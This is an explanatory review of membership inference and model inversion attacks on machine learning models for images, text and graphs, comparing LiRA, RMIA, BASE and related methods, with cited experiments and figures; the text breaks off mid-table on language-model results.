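# Privacy attacks on machine learning across images, text and graphs: what transfers and what depends on the data

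## What the two attacks are, and what it means for one to transfer

Membership inference and model inversion are attacks on the privacy of the data behind a machine learning model. In membership inference, the attacker already has a record, such as a photograph or a patient's file, and wants to know whether the developer trained the model on it. In model inversion, the attacker tries to reconstruct private data, or sensitive features of it, from what the trained model exposes. Both attacks began with medical data. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces membership inference to work by Homer and colleagues on genomic statistics. *Privacy Leakage on DNNs* (Fang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) traces model inversion to a study of dosing for the blood thinner warfarin, in which the attackers recovered patients' genetic markers.

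Membership in a training set can itself be sensitive information. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain infection, anyone who learns that a person's file was in the training set also learns that the person was diagnosed with it.

### What goes into a model and what comes out

A model receives an image as a grid of numbers. Each image in CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers in all. These values are nearly continuous, so an attacker can make one pixel slightly redder and still have an image. Text is a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, and there are no intermediate values between tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, which can change by small amounts, but most points near a token's embedding correspond to no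 token. A graph consists of a table of each node's features (in a social network, perhaps a member's age and interests) and an adjacency matrix, which has a 1 wherever two nodes share a link and a 0 everywhere else. An attacker can therefore add or remove a link but cannot change it by a small amount.

For an input $x$, a classifier gives each possible label $y$ a probability $f(x)_y$, called its confidence in that label. The usual training loss is $\ell = -\log f(x)_y$, where $y$ is the correct label, so a confidence of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01 and a confidence of 0.5 gives 0.69. A language model is a classifier whose labels are the possible next tokens, and its loss on a passage is the average of its losses on the tokens.

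The gradient is the set of slopes of the loss: how much the loss would change if each of the model's parameters $\theta$ rose a little. Training moves the parameters in small steps against those slopes,

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \sum_{(x,y)} \nabla_\theta\, \ell(f_\theta(x), y),$$

where the sum runs over a batch of training records and $\eta$ is a small constant. An attacker who has the parameters can also hold them fixed and compute slopes with respect to the input. Those show which change to which pixel would raise the model's confidence, and much of model inversion on images relies on them.

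Graph neural networks add a complication, because they do not process nodes one at a time. Each layer recomputes a node's embedding from its own previous embedding and those of its neighbours. Lassila, Östman and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks*, write this step, known as message passing, as

$$h_v^{(\ell+1)} = \mathrm{UPDATE}\big(h_v^{(\ell)},\ \mathrm{AGGREGATE}(\{h_u^{(\ell)} : u \in \mathcal{N}(v)\})\big).$$

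Here $h_v^{(\ell)}$ is the embedding of node $v$ at layer $\ell$, and $\mathcal{N}(v)$ is its set of neighbours. AGGREGATE combines the neighbours regardless of order, for instance by averaging, and UPDATE merges the result with the node's own embedding. After $L$ layers, the embedding depends on every node within $L$ links of $v$. A node's confidence score therefore depends partly on its neighbours, and adding one node to a training graph shifts the losses of the nodes around it.

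### Membership inference as a game

Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, a survey of privacy definitions, describe membership inference as a game of the kind cryptographers use. A challenger draws a training set from some source of records, trains a model on it, and flips a fair coin. On heads, the challenger picks a record from the training set; on tails, the challenger draws a fresh one from the same source. The attacker receives the model and the record, then guesses how the coin fell. An attacker who ignores the model will be right half the time, so if an attacker can reliably do better, the model leaks membership.

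Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, exclude training records from the fresh draw, so that a supposed non-member is never actually a member. Salem and colleagues point out that this can let an attacker do well without consulting the model. Suppose one record makes up half of everything the source produces. It is almost certainly in the training set, so it almost never turns up as a non-member, and the attacker can simply answer "member" whenever it appears.

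The simplest real attack classifies a record as a member when the model's loss on it falls below a threshold. Stronger attacks, such as the likelihood ratio attack LiRA, compare that loss with the record's losses under shadow models, which the attacker trains, some with the record and some without it. The game measures average risk when the record is picked at random, but something closer to worst-case risk when the attacker picks it, because the attacker will choose an outlier that a model would get wrong unless it had trained on it.

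The game has to change for graphs. In the version of Lassila and colleagues, the challenger selects some of the nodes, keeps the links among them, and trains a model on that subgraph. The attacker sees the whole graph and must decide whether a given node was in the subgraph. Here the record is a node, but it could also be a link or an entire graph, such as a molecule. In text, a record may likewise be a sentence, a document or everything one person wrote. The choice of record affects the results because, as Salem and colleagues note, it is easier to decide whether a person's whole collection was in the training data than whether one item from it was.

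### Model inversion as a search

In *SoK*, a study of reconstruction attacks on image models, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) call membership inference a decision problem and reconstruction a search problem. An attacker with a perfect membership test could reconstruct the training set by testing every candidate on a list that included all the training records. No such list is feasible for images, because there are too many possible images. If each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR image can take 256 values, there are about $10^{7398}$ possibilities.

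So the attacker searches with guidance. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Inversion Attacks*, give the common form for images:

$$\hat{x}^* = \arg\min_{\hat{x}}\ \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(\hat{x}), y) + \lambda\, \mathcal{R}(\hat{x}).$$

The attacker adjusts a candidate $\hat{x}$ until the model's output matches a target $y$, such as the name of a person whom a face classifier recognises. The term $\mathcal{R}$ penalises implausible candidates, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. $\mathcal{R}$ may be a simple smoothness rule, or the attacker may replace it with a generative prior, a separate model of realistic images. In the warfarin attack, there were few enough candidates to check them all. The attackers knew a patient's dose and other attributes, and chose the most probable genotype among the combinations consistent with both.

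Researchers disagree about what an inversion has to recover. NIST reserves the term for attacks that recover class representatives, such as an image that resembles a person's training photographs without reproducing any of them. Zhou and colleagues also include attacks that recover actual training examples or sensitive characteristics. Their broader definition suits a comparison across kinds of data, because attacks on text and graphs often try to recover particular sentences or links. Under the narrow definition, it is also unclear whose privacy is at stake. Salem and colleagues observe that a successful inversion may reveal something about people who were never in the training set, and leave open whether that is a privacy risk. The warfarin attack raises the same question, because the connection between genotype and dose holds for patients in general, including those outside the training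 set.

For links in a graph, there is almost no difference between the two attacks. Each pair of nodes either has a link or doesn't, so reconstructing the adjacency matrix means making a yes-or-no decision for every pair. Lassila and colleagues therefore classify attacks on the presence of specific edges as membership inference, while Zhou and colleagues list link stealing under model inversion.

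### Four neighbouring attacks

In gradient inversion, the attacker reconstructs training inputs from the gradients computed on them. The usual setting is federated learning, where clients keep their data and send a server only model updates. Zhou and colleagues use the training gradient to distinguish this attack from model inversion, which works from a finished model's outputs, parameters or representations.

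Training-data extraction applies to generative models. The attacker samples from the model until it produces memorised training examples, either collecting any that appear or looking for something specific, such as the four digits that complete "the PIN is". A membership test can help separate real training text from text the model made up. However, *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) found no correlation between extraction and success at membership inference, so a low success rate for one attack does not imply a low rate for the other.

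In attribute inference, an attacker who knows part of a training record infers the missing field. The attack overlaps technically with model inversion, and it was first formally defined under that name. Salem and colleagues distinguish the two by where the target comes from, which is the training set in attribute inference and the wider population in model inversion.

Model stealing, which NIST calls model extraction, copies the model itself and is a different attack from training-data extraction, despite the similar name. It matters here mainly because attackers who have a good copy can inspect its parameters and mount attacks that the original's public interface would not allow.

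### What the attacker can see

Most published attacks assume one of five kinds of access.

| The attacker sees | Typical setting | What the attacker can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted label only | Spam filter | Whether the model gets a record right and, with many queries, roughly how far the record lies from a decision boundary |
| Confidence scores | Cloud prediction service | The loss on any record whose label the attacker knows |
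| Embeddings | Text-search service; published node embeddings | How similar records are; material for training a decoder that maps vectors back to data |
| Parameters | Model on a user's phone; openly released model | All of the above, plus internal activations and gradients with respect to the input |
| Training gradients | Server in federated learning | The change to the model that one client's batch called for |

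Researchers call access through queries alone "black-box" and access to the model's parameters "white-box". Two attacks with the same access may still differ greatly in the background knowledge they require. Shadow models require data similar to the training set, a generative prior for faces requires public images of faces, and some attacks on graphs assume that the attacker already has every node's features.

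### Measuring success

A membership attack gives each record a score and labels it a member if the score is above some threshold. The true positive rate is the share of members it labels correctly, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members it wrongly labels as members. Lowering the threshold raises both. The area under the curve of true positive rate against false positive rate, or AUC, is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member.

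Carlini and colleagues argue persuasively that such averages don't show whether an attack can identify any members with confidence. They compare an attack that identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses on everyone else with one that is right 50.05% of the time on every user. Both have the same accuracy, but the first is a serious breach and the second is practically useless. The first attack's AUC is only about 0.51. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%. By that measure, the simple loss threshold caught no members on their CIFAR-10 image classifier, although it was right 60% of the time. It was good at recognising non-members, whose losses were sometimes very high. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) makes the same criticism of most attacks that do not adjust for how hard each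 record is.

Advantage is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. When half the candidates are members, 60% accuracy means an advantage of 0.2. Outside the game the base rate is seldom one half, and then precision, the share of accusations that are correct, may be far lower than the advantage suggests. Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, give the formula

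$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{TPR} + \gamma \cdot \text{FPR}},$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates and $\gamma$ is the number of non-members per member among the candidates. Take 100 members and 10,000 non-members. An attack that catches 99% of the members and accuses 1% of the non-members has an advantage of 0.98, but it names 99 people correctly and 100 wrongly. Jayaraman and colleagues consider low base rates the normal case, as when the members are a hospital's patients in an epidemic and the candidates are a whole city. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) has a counterexample: an attacker may know that someone took part in one of two medical studies and want to find out which. That is a base rate of one half, though it takes a well-informed attacker to be in that position.

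Reconstruction is harder to score, even on images alone. A classifier can check whether a reconstructed face belongs to the right person, but Wen and colleagues produced images resembling random noise that such a classifier accepted with confidence above 0.9. Pixel-by-pixel similarity gives a good score to an attack that reproduces one training image repeatedly. Measures that compare whole sets of images can also mislead. On one of these, where lower is better, a method with some uninformative output scored better (about 235) than a method that produced visible faces (about 358).

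No common scale measures an attack's success across images, text and graphs. Pixel error falls gradually as a reconstructed image improves. A text token is either right or wrong, but a paraphrase that reveals a medical condition may share hardly any words with the original. Accuracy is misleading for links because few pairs of nodes are linked. A graph with 2,500 nodes and 5,300 links has about 3.1 million possible pairs, so an attack that always answers "no link" is right 99.8% of the time. Researchers therefore use AUC or average precision for links, and neither has a pixel equivalent. A claim that inversion works better on faces than on social networks has no clear meaning unless it includes what the attacker gained in each case.

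### Three senses of transfer

An attack can carry over from one kind of data to another in three ways. A *principle* transfers when the same cause of leakage is present, for example when models are more confident on records they trained on. An *algorithm* transfers when the same procedure still runs after adaptation, for example using the loss on a passage instead of an image. A *success rate* transfers when the adapted attack does about as well as the original under comparable conditions. One kind of transfer doesn't guarantee the next, because there may be no known algorithm that exploits the cause of leakage, and an adapted algorithm may run but have little success.

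"Transfer" can also mean reusing an attack trained on one dataset against a model trained on another. *ML-Leaks* (2018) introduced a "data transferring attack" of this kind, in which the attacker trains a classifier to tell members from non-members. The classifier uses only the target model's three highest confidence scores, so it can be applied to both image and text models. A classifier trained on shopping records detected members of a newsgroup dataset with a precision of 0.93, against 0.88 for one trained on newsgroup data. This is good evidence that overconfidence follows a similar pattern across datasets. We can infer little about language models from it, because the target was a small classifier that received each document as a table of word weights, without the word order.

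LiRA shows that an attack can transfer in some of the three senses without transferring in all of them. Hayes and colleagues adapted it to language models of the GPT-2 design with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, using 128 shadow models per attack. The principle and the algorithm both transferred, since the attack clearly beat guessing. But with a single pass over a training set of the recommended size, as is common in large training runs, AUC never reached 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.553. The attack in *ML-Leaks* had reached a precision and recall of 0.95 on CIFAR-100 images, against a classifier whose accuracy was 78 percentage points higher on its training data than on new data. The two experiments differ in how the models were trained as well as in the kind of data. When Hayes and colleagues trained a 44-million-parameter model twice on half the text instead of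 once on all of it, AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744, so at least part of the shortfall comes from how developers train language models rather than from the data being text.

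## Overconfidence as evidence of membership, worked out on image classifiers

Classifiers tend to be more confident on images they trained on than on new images from the same source, and membership inference treats this overconfidence as evidence. The argument has three premises:

1. Training lowers the loss on members more than on non-members.
2. Part of that difference remains after allowing for how easy each record is to classify.
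3. An attacker who lacks the training set can still estimate the difference.

Image classifiers are good for testing the argument because each image is a separate record and the models are small enough for researchers to train hundreds of them.

### From Shokri to BASE

Reza Shokri and colleagues introduced shadow models in 2017 and, as Lassila and colleagues describe, used their outputs to train a second classifier that tells members from non-members. In 2018 Samuel Yeom and colleagues proposed a much simpler attack that applies a single threshold to the loss. A year later Alexandre Sablayrolles and colleagues derived the optimal decision rule. Under mild assumptions, this rule depends on the model only through its loss on the record, so an attacker can use confidence scores without seeing the parameters.

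The attacks LiRA (Carlini and colleagues, 2021), RMIA (Zarifzadeh and colleagues, 2024) and BASE (Lassila and colleagues, 2025) all compare the target model's confidence on a record with the confidence of shadow models on the same record.

### A single threshold on the loss

Training directly reduces a model's loss on the training records, but reduces its loss on other records only to the extent that they resemble the training data. For example, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, trained CIFAR-10 classifiers using the recipe from the original LiRA experiments. The average loss was 0.0032 on training images and 0.2272 on test images, 71 times as high.

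Yeom's attack uses only this difference. When Carlini and colleagues tested it on a CIFAR-10 classifier, it identified no members at a false positive rate of 0.1% and did no better than guessing at any false positive rate below 20%. Half the images they tested were members, but only 48% of the 1% with the lowest loss were, even though the attack should be most reliable there. The 1% with the highest loss were all non-members.

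Any competent model will be confident about a clear photograph of a ship at sea, whether or not it trained on that photograph, so the images with the lowest losses include many easy non-members. A high loss is more informative, because a model is seldom badly wrong about an image it has trained on many times. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, point out that early attacks used one threshold for all records and that adjusting the threshold to each record makes membership inference much stronger.

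### LiRA step by step

LiRA allows for difficulty by using shadow models to estimate what score to expect on each image, with and without training on it.

1. The attacker trains many shadow models, each on a random half of a dataset similar to the target's. Jebreel and Sánchez trained 256, and arranged the halves so that each image was in the training sets of exactly 128.
2. The attacker notes each shadow model's confidence $p$ in the image's correct label and converts it to a score, $\phi(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$.
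3. The attacker fits a normal curve to the scores from models that trained on the image, with mean $\mu_{\text{in}}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{in}}$, and another to the scores from models that did not, with $\mu_{\text{out}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{out}}$.
4. The attacker queries the target model, converts its confidence to a score $s$, and divides the height of one curve at $s$ by the height of the other:

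$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(s;\ \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(s;\ \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}.$$

5. If this likelihood ratio exceeds a threshold, the attacker calls the image a member.

The conversion in step 2 spreads out values that would otherwise bunch up just below 1. A confidence of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.99 becomes 4.60 and 0.999 becomes 6.91. The converted scores are also roughly normally distributed, so the attacker needs to estimate only four numbers per image.

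LiRA uses a likelihood ratio because, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test catches more members at a given false positive rate than a threshold on that ratio. Applying the lemma exactly would require the probability of obtaining the whole model, with all its parameters, which nobody can calculate. Carlini and colleagues instead used the probability of a single number, the model's loss on the image. LiRA is therefore optimal only among attacks that rely on that loss, and only if the normal curves fit.

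Suppose the target model has a confidence of 0.99 on an image, which is a score of 4.60. The shadow models that trained on the image have a mean score of 5 and the others have a mean of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The target's score is 0.4 below the mean for members and 2.6 above the mean for non-members, so

$$\Lambda = \frac{e^{-0.4^2/2}}{e^{-2.6^2/2}} = e^{3.3} \approx 27.$$

The score is 27 times as likely if the target trained on the image than if it did not. For an easy image, the shadow models have a mean of 5 whether or not they trained on it. The same confidence of 0.99 then gives a ratio of 1, and the attacker learns nothing. Yeom's attack would treat the two images identically.

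In experiments, members and non-members still differ after this adjustment. On the CIFAR-10 classifiers of Jebreel and Sánchez, a single threshold identified 0.1% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the same as guessing, while LiRA identified 10.3%. LiRA does better partly because it queries the model with 18 versions of each image, including mirrored and slightly shifted copies.

This full procedure, called online LiRA, requires shadow models that trained on the image, so an attacker with a new image to test may have to train new models. The offline version, which takes less computation, uses only models that did not train on the image and calculates how often a non-member would score at least as high as the target did. In the example, that is about 0.5% of the time for the harder image and 66% for the easy one. Offline LiRA identified 3.3% of members, compared with 10.3% for the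 online version. Both versions require a lot of computation, which limits the attack's use on large language models. Jebreel and Sánchez needed about 29 hours to train their 256 shadow models, compared with seven minutes for a single model.

### RMIA and BASE

BASE needs only an average from its $K$ shadow models $g_1, \dots, g_K$. Without the terms that have no effect on the ranking of images, its score is

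$$\frac{f(x)_y}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k(x)_y},$$

the target's confidence in the correct label divided by the shadow models' mean confidence. If half the shadow models in the example trained on the image, this comes to about 1.08 for the harder image and 1.00 for the easy one. The order is the same as LiRA's, although the values are much closer together. BASE can also convert its score into a probability of membership. At a base rate of one half, it would give the harder image 52%, whereas LiRA's ratio of 27 implies 96%. An attacker would do better to use BASE's output as a ranking than to take it as a probability.

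RMIA compares the image with other records from the same population. For each of these, it estimates how many times more likely the target model would be if it had trained on the image than if it had trained on the other record. The score is the share of records for which this ratio is at least a chosen value $\gamma$. Lassila and colleagues proved that online RMIA with $\gamma = 1$ is equivalent to BASE. At that setting, RMIA's score is the share of population records whose confidence ratio, as BASE defines it, is no higher than the image's own. Replacing these ratios with their ranks keeps the images in the same order, so for any threshold on one attack there is a threshold on the other that flags the same images as members. BASE takes less compute because it queries the models only on the image, while RMIA also queries them on the population records.

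Lassila and colleagues tested attacks on CIFAR-10 with eight shadow models. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, BASE and RMIA each identified 1.19% of members, and LiRA identified 0.85%. With 32 shadow models, the rates rose to 1.66% for BASE and RMIA and 1.32% for LiRA. LiRA has more to estimate, so it gains more from extra shadow models, and Jebreel and Sánchez cite evidence that RMIA no longer outperforms it when the attacker has more than 128. For graphs, Lassila and colleagues derived a separate attack, G-BASE, that takes a node's neighbours into account.

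All these attacks depend on confidence in the correct label, which can be high for reasons other than membership. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that imperceptible changes to images can cause non-members to be classified as members.

### What a likelihood ratio means at a low base rate

To turn a likelihood ratio into a probability, the attacker also needs the base rate $\pi$. By Bayes' rule,

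$$\frac{P(\text{member} \mid s)}{P(\text{non-member} \mid s)} = \Lambda \cdot \frac{\pi}{1 - \pi}.$$

A ratio of 27 gives a 96% probability of membership if half the candidates are members and 75% if a tenth are. At a base rate of 1%, the odds are 27 to 99 and the probability is about 21%, so roughly four in five accusations at this score would be wrong. Even odds at that base rate would require a ratio of 99. In the example, the target's confidence would have to be 0.9935 instead of 0.99, so a difference in the third decimal place can change the verdict.

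A probability of 21% is still about 21 times the base rate. It would be poor evidence against any one person but would help someone decide whom to investigate further. Jebreel and Sánchez likewise say that moderate precision weakens individual accusations without removing the privacy risk.

### LiRA on better-trained models

Jebreel and Sánchez argue that earlier evaluations overstated LiRA's power by testing it on overconfident models. They kept the 256 shadow models but trained the classifiers differently. Each model served once as the target, with the others as shadow models.

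Their measures against overfitting, known as regularisation, included rotating and recolouring the training images and pasting patches of one image into another. They also switched off a random 10% of units in parts of the network during training and penalised large parameters more heavily. A third group of models added transfer learning, starting from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. These models needed only five passes over CIFAR-10 instead of up to 100.

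| CIFAR-10 model | Test accuracy | Test loss ÷ training loss | Members caught at 0.1% false positives | Precision at 50% base rate | Precision at 10% | Precision at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LiRA recipe | 93.6% | 71 | 10.3% | 99% | 92% | 51% |
| With regularisation | 94.1% | 1.9 | 2.7% | 95% | 73% | 22% |
| With transfer learning as well | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.5% | 84% | 37% | 5% |

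The figures are for online LiRA, and the precision columns use thresholds that the attacker estimates from shadow models. With about 25,000 members and 25,000 non-members per target, the attack correctly identified about 2,570 members at first, then 680, then 130, and each time wrongly flagged about 25 non-members. The classifiers' accuracy improved at each step, so the developer did not have to sacrifice it to lower the average risk.

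The transfer-learning models also had a different architecture, but that doesn't explain the result. When Jebreel and Sánchez pretrained the original architecture on ImageNet too, LiRA identified 0.8% of members. The experiment tested privacy only for the CIFAR-10 images, not for the ImageNet photographs used in pretraining.

Test accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference between the first two models. The gap between training and test accuracy was 6.3 percentage points under the original recipe and 4.7 with regularisation, while the loss ratio fell from 71 to 1.9. Accuracy depends only on whether the correct label is ranked first. If a model gives the correct label a confidence of 0.9999 on a member and 0.9 on a non-member, it classifies both correctly, but the losses are about 0.0001 and 0.105, a thousandfold difference. LiRA's converted scores for the two are 9.2 and 2.2.

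Carlini and colleagues could describe their CIFAR-10 model as not overfit because it had been trained with standard measures against overfitting and its training and test accuracy differed by only 8 points. In the later study, regularisation worked mainly by making the model less confident on its training images. Training loss rose about 42-fold, to 0.135, while test loss rose slightly.

*On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives theoretical support for this explanation. It shows that LiRA's advantage grows as a model's confidence departs from its actual accuracy and shrinks as the model's predictions become more uncertain.

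Jebreel and Sánchez found that the loss ratio rose with LiRA's success across 41 configurations, and they propose it as a warning sign that takes little compute. Their results suggest it is a rough guide. Under the original recipe, CIFAR-100 models had a ratio of only 10, yet LiRA identified 15.8% of their members, more than on CIFAR-10, where the ratio was 71. A low ratio can also mean that the model has learned very little. With an excessive penalty on large parameters, the ratio was 1.00 and test accuracy was 19%.

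They also argue that the models most vulnerable to LiRA are the least suitable for sensitive fields, which require accurate and well-regularised models. On a set of traffic-sign photographs, where the classifier was nearly 99% accurate even without the extra measures, LiRA identified only 0.3% of members. But they acknowledge that models may still overfit when data are scarce or some classes are rare. A hospital studying a rare disease could easily be in that position, and membership in its training set would be especially sensitive.

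### Setting the threshold without the answers

Even with good shadow models, an attacker must choose a threshold. Researchers usually set it using the target's own records, whose membership they know but a real attacker would not. With 25,000 non-members and a false positive rate of 0.001%, this guarantees a flattering precision of 100%. The permitted error is a quarter of one image, so the threshold must exclude every non-member.

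Jebreel and Sánchez instead took the median threshold from the shadow models. On the regularised CIFAR-10 models, the false positive rate then averaged 0.033%, 33 times the intended rate, and varied widely between targets. At a base rate of 1%, precision averaged 67%, with a standard deviation of 35 points. Less extreme thresholds carry over better. Lassila and colleagues used thresholds from simulated targets to aim for a false positive rate of 1% on citation networks, and got rates between about 0.8% and 1.4%. An attacker can therefore estimate the members' advantage reasonably well, but will find it much harder to set a threshold that almost no non-member exceeds.

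RMIA was supposed to avoid this difficulty, since its designers argued that a threshold of 0.99 would produce a false positive rate of 1%. Lassila and colleagues found rates of only 0.1% to 0.2% on CIFAR-10, so the threshold is stricter than intended and misses members that the attack could have caught.

### The most exposed images

The rates at which LiRA caught members in these experiments are averages, which can hide records at much greater risk. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from Aerni and colleagues in which the average true positive rate was 4% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. For individual records it reached 99.9%, so an attacker could identify them almost every time a model trained on them.

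Regularisation may still leave some images exposed. Jebreel and Sánchez repeated the experiment on regularised CIFAR-10 models 12 times, changing only the random seeds. For 401 of the 50,000 images, there was at least one run in which LiRA detected membership in 64 or more of the 128 models trained on the image and gave no false positives on the other 128. No image met that standard in all 12 runs. The evidence is limited, because zero errors in 128 models is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 2%. Still, the fall in the average from 10.3% to 2.7% may do little to protect people whose images are among the 401.

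LiRA often flagged different images as vulnerable in different runs. At an intended false positive rate of 0.001%, it flagged 4,833 images in at least one of the 12 runs, but only 367 of them (7.6%) in all 12. At 0.1%, the overlap was 15%. These figures overstate the inconsistency, because the overlap among 12 runs is bound to be smaller than the overlap between two. Any two runs shared about half the images that either had flagged.

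Much of the disagreement was about images near the cut-off. When an image was in the top 1% in one run but not in another, it was usually still in the top 6%. Across all images, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.83 between runs. Jebreel and Sánchez reasonably conclude that LiRA is better at ranking images by risk than at picking out a short list from a single run. As they also note, the disagreement doesn't make a released model safe, because that model may still expose someone's photograph even if a retrained one might not.

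Jälkö and colleagues identify a bias that makes LiRA look stronger than it is. Researchers usually draw every shadow training set from one fixed dataset, so the sets overlap and the shadow models vary too little. If each set is half the dataset, the variance due to the choice of data is only about half what it should be. In the earlier example, if the true variance were 2 instead of 1, the likelihood ratio would fall from 27 to about 5. This is the extreme case because it assumes that all the variance comes from the choice of data, and the bias doesn't affect variance from the randomness of training. Jebreel and Sánchez also trained on halves of a fixed dataset, so the bias could inflate even their lower figures.

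A second problem is that one threshold on the likelihood ratio gives different images different false positive rates. In the example, a non-member would exceed a ratio of 27 about 0.5% of the time. For an image with means of 3 and 2 instead of 5 and 2, the figure is about 0.007%. A reported rate of 0.1% may therefore be an average over images with very different rates. Offline LiRA avoids this if the normal curves fit, because its score is based on the chance that a model not trained on the image would be at least as confident on it.

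Jebreel and Sánchez suggest that differential privacy, which limits the risk to every record, may become unnecessary when models generalise well. Their average results are too weak to support that conclusion. Carlini and colleagues cite work by Vitaly Feldman and others suggesting that a model may have to memorise some records to reach the best possible accuracy. If so, a model could generalise very well and still expose a few of its training images almost completely.

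## Membership inference on text and language models

The loss test carries over from images to text by way of a passage's average loss per token. For a passage $x$ of $T$ tokens,

$$\ell(x) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $p$ is the model's probability for each token given the ones before it. A single threshold on this loss has the same weakness as with photographs. Any competent model will predict the text of a common software licence, whether or not the developer trained on one particular copy, and will do badly on a list of rare surnames.

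### Correcting for difficulty without shadow models

On images, LiRA corrects for the difficulty of each example by training many shadow models. Few researchers can afford to train even one large language model, so they have looked for corrections that need less computation. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) compares the main ones.

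The compression score divides a passage's loss by the passage's size after zlib compression. Repetitive text has a low loss because it is predictable, but it also compresses to very little, so the division stops it from being mistaken for a member.

The neighbourhood score subtracts the average loss of $n$ slightly altered copies $\tilde{x}_i$:

$$\ell(x) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\tilde{x}_i).$$

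An attacker can test for membership by comparing the model's loss on a passage with its loss on slightly altered versions, called neighbours. If the model trained on the passage, the exact wording should have a lower loss than the neighbours, whereas a passage that is just easy to predict should have neighbours that are easy too. But the attacker has to replace whole tokens to make neighbours, and a clumsy replacement raises a neighbour's loss for reasons unrelated to membership.

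Min-K% averages the loss over only the $k$% of tokens that the model found least likely, because any model can predict common words easily and their loss reveals little about membership. Suppose a passage has 99 tokens with a probability of 0.9 and one surname with a probability of 0.01. If training raises the surname's probability to 0.1, the average loss falls by about 15%, from 0.150 to 0.127. With $k = 1$, the score depends on the surname alone and falls by half, from 4.6 to 2.3.

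A fourth correction subtracts the passage's loss under another language model. This is the closest to LiRA, but it works well only if the other model was trained on similar text that doesn't include the passage. Duan and colleagues found suitable models hard to find because most developers collect much of the same web text.

They tested all of these attacks on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters and were trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. On the largest model, the plain loss had an AUC of 0.513. The compression, neighbourhood and Min-K% scores had AUCs between 0.511 and 0.521, and comparison with another model reached 0.558. Code from GitHub was the only kind of text on which any attack exceeded 0.6.

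### Test sets that gave the answer away

Earlier papers had reported AUCs of around 0.8 for similar attacks. The difference came mostly from how researchers chose the non-members. Developers of large models seldom set aside a random sample of their data for testing, so researchers usually took non-members from text written after the model's training cutoff.

One widely used test set took its members from Wikipedia pages on events before 2017 and its non-members from pages dated after the start of 2023. The best published attack caught 43.2% of members at a false positive rate of 5%, with an AUC of 0.84. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) trained a classifier based only on which words a page contains, without querying the language model, and it caught 94.7%. Even a rule that labels a page a member if its latest date is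 before 2023 caught 52.3%.

Das and colleagues beat the best reported attack on all eight test sets they examined, without using the model. In one test set, the members were all the arXiv papers in a model's training data and the non-members were papers from the following month. Answering "member" whenever a paper cited nothing from 2022 or later caught 10.6% of members with no false positives. The best attack on the model had caught 5.9% at a false positive rate of 1%.

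Narrowing the gap in dates reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Papers from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely as papers from February to contain either "GPT-4" or a term from one conference's template. For those two months, the classifier led only narrowly, 2.7% to 2.5%. These results don't prove that the published attacks extracted nothing from the models, but an attack's score isn't evidence that it extracted anything if a word count does better.

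Researchers can also introduce a difference between members and non-members while trying to remove one. Developers often delete duplicates from the training set, and some evaluators then delete any non-member that overlaps with it. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why this fails. Suppose a collection contains two copies of a rare document. If both end up in the training set, one is deleted, but if both end up in the test set, both remain, because nobody compares the test documents with one another. Members and non-members then differ slightly, and on some splits of this sort a word-counting classifier has reached an AUC of 0.86.

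Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by using models whose developers released both the shuffled order of the training data and snapshots from partway through training. For a given snapshot, text earlier in the order is a member and later text is a non-member, so the two groups differ only by chance. Their word-based classifiers scored between 0.490 and 0.505 on the Pile. The attacks did hardly better, with AUCs from 0.487 to 0.513 across five Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. None was significantly above 0.5, but the standard errors were about 0.013, so the experiment could have missed a small advantage, such as an AUC of 0.52.

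### LiRA on 4,000 language models

An attack that uses little compute may fail because the model retains little information about its training texts or because the attack can't detect that information. To address this ambiguity, Hayes and colleagues ran LiRA itself. They trained more than 4,000 models with the GPT-2 architecture on C4, a collection of web text. In the largest experiments, each training set was a random half of a pool of about 100 million texts.

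Most of their models made a single pass over the data and read 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that a well-known scaling law recommends. With 128 shadow models per attack, LiRA had these AUCs:

| Parameters (millions) | 10 | 85 | 140 | 302 | 489 | 604 | 1,018 |
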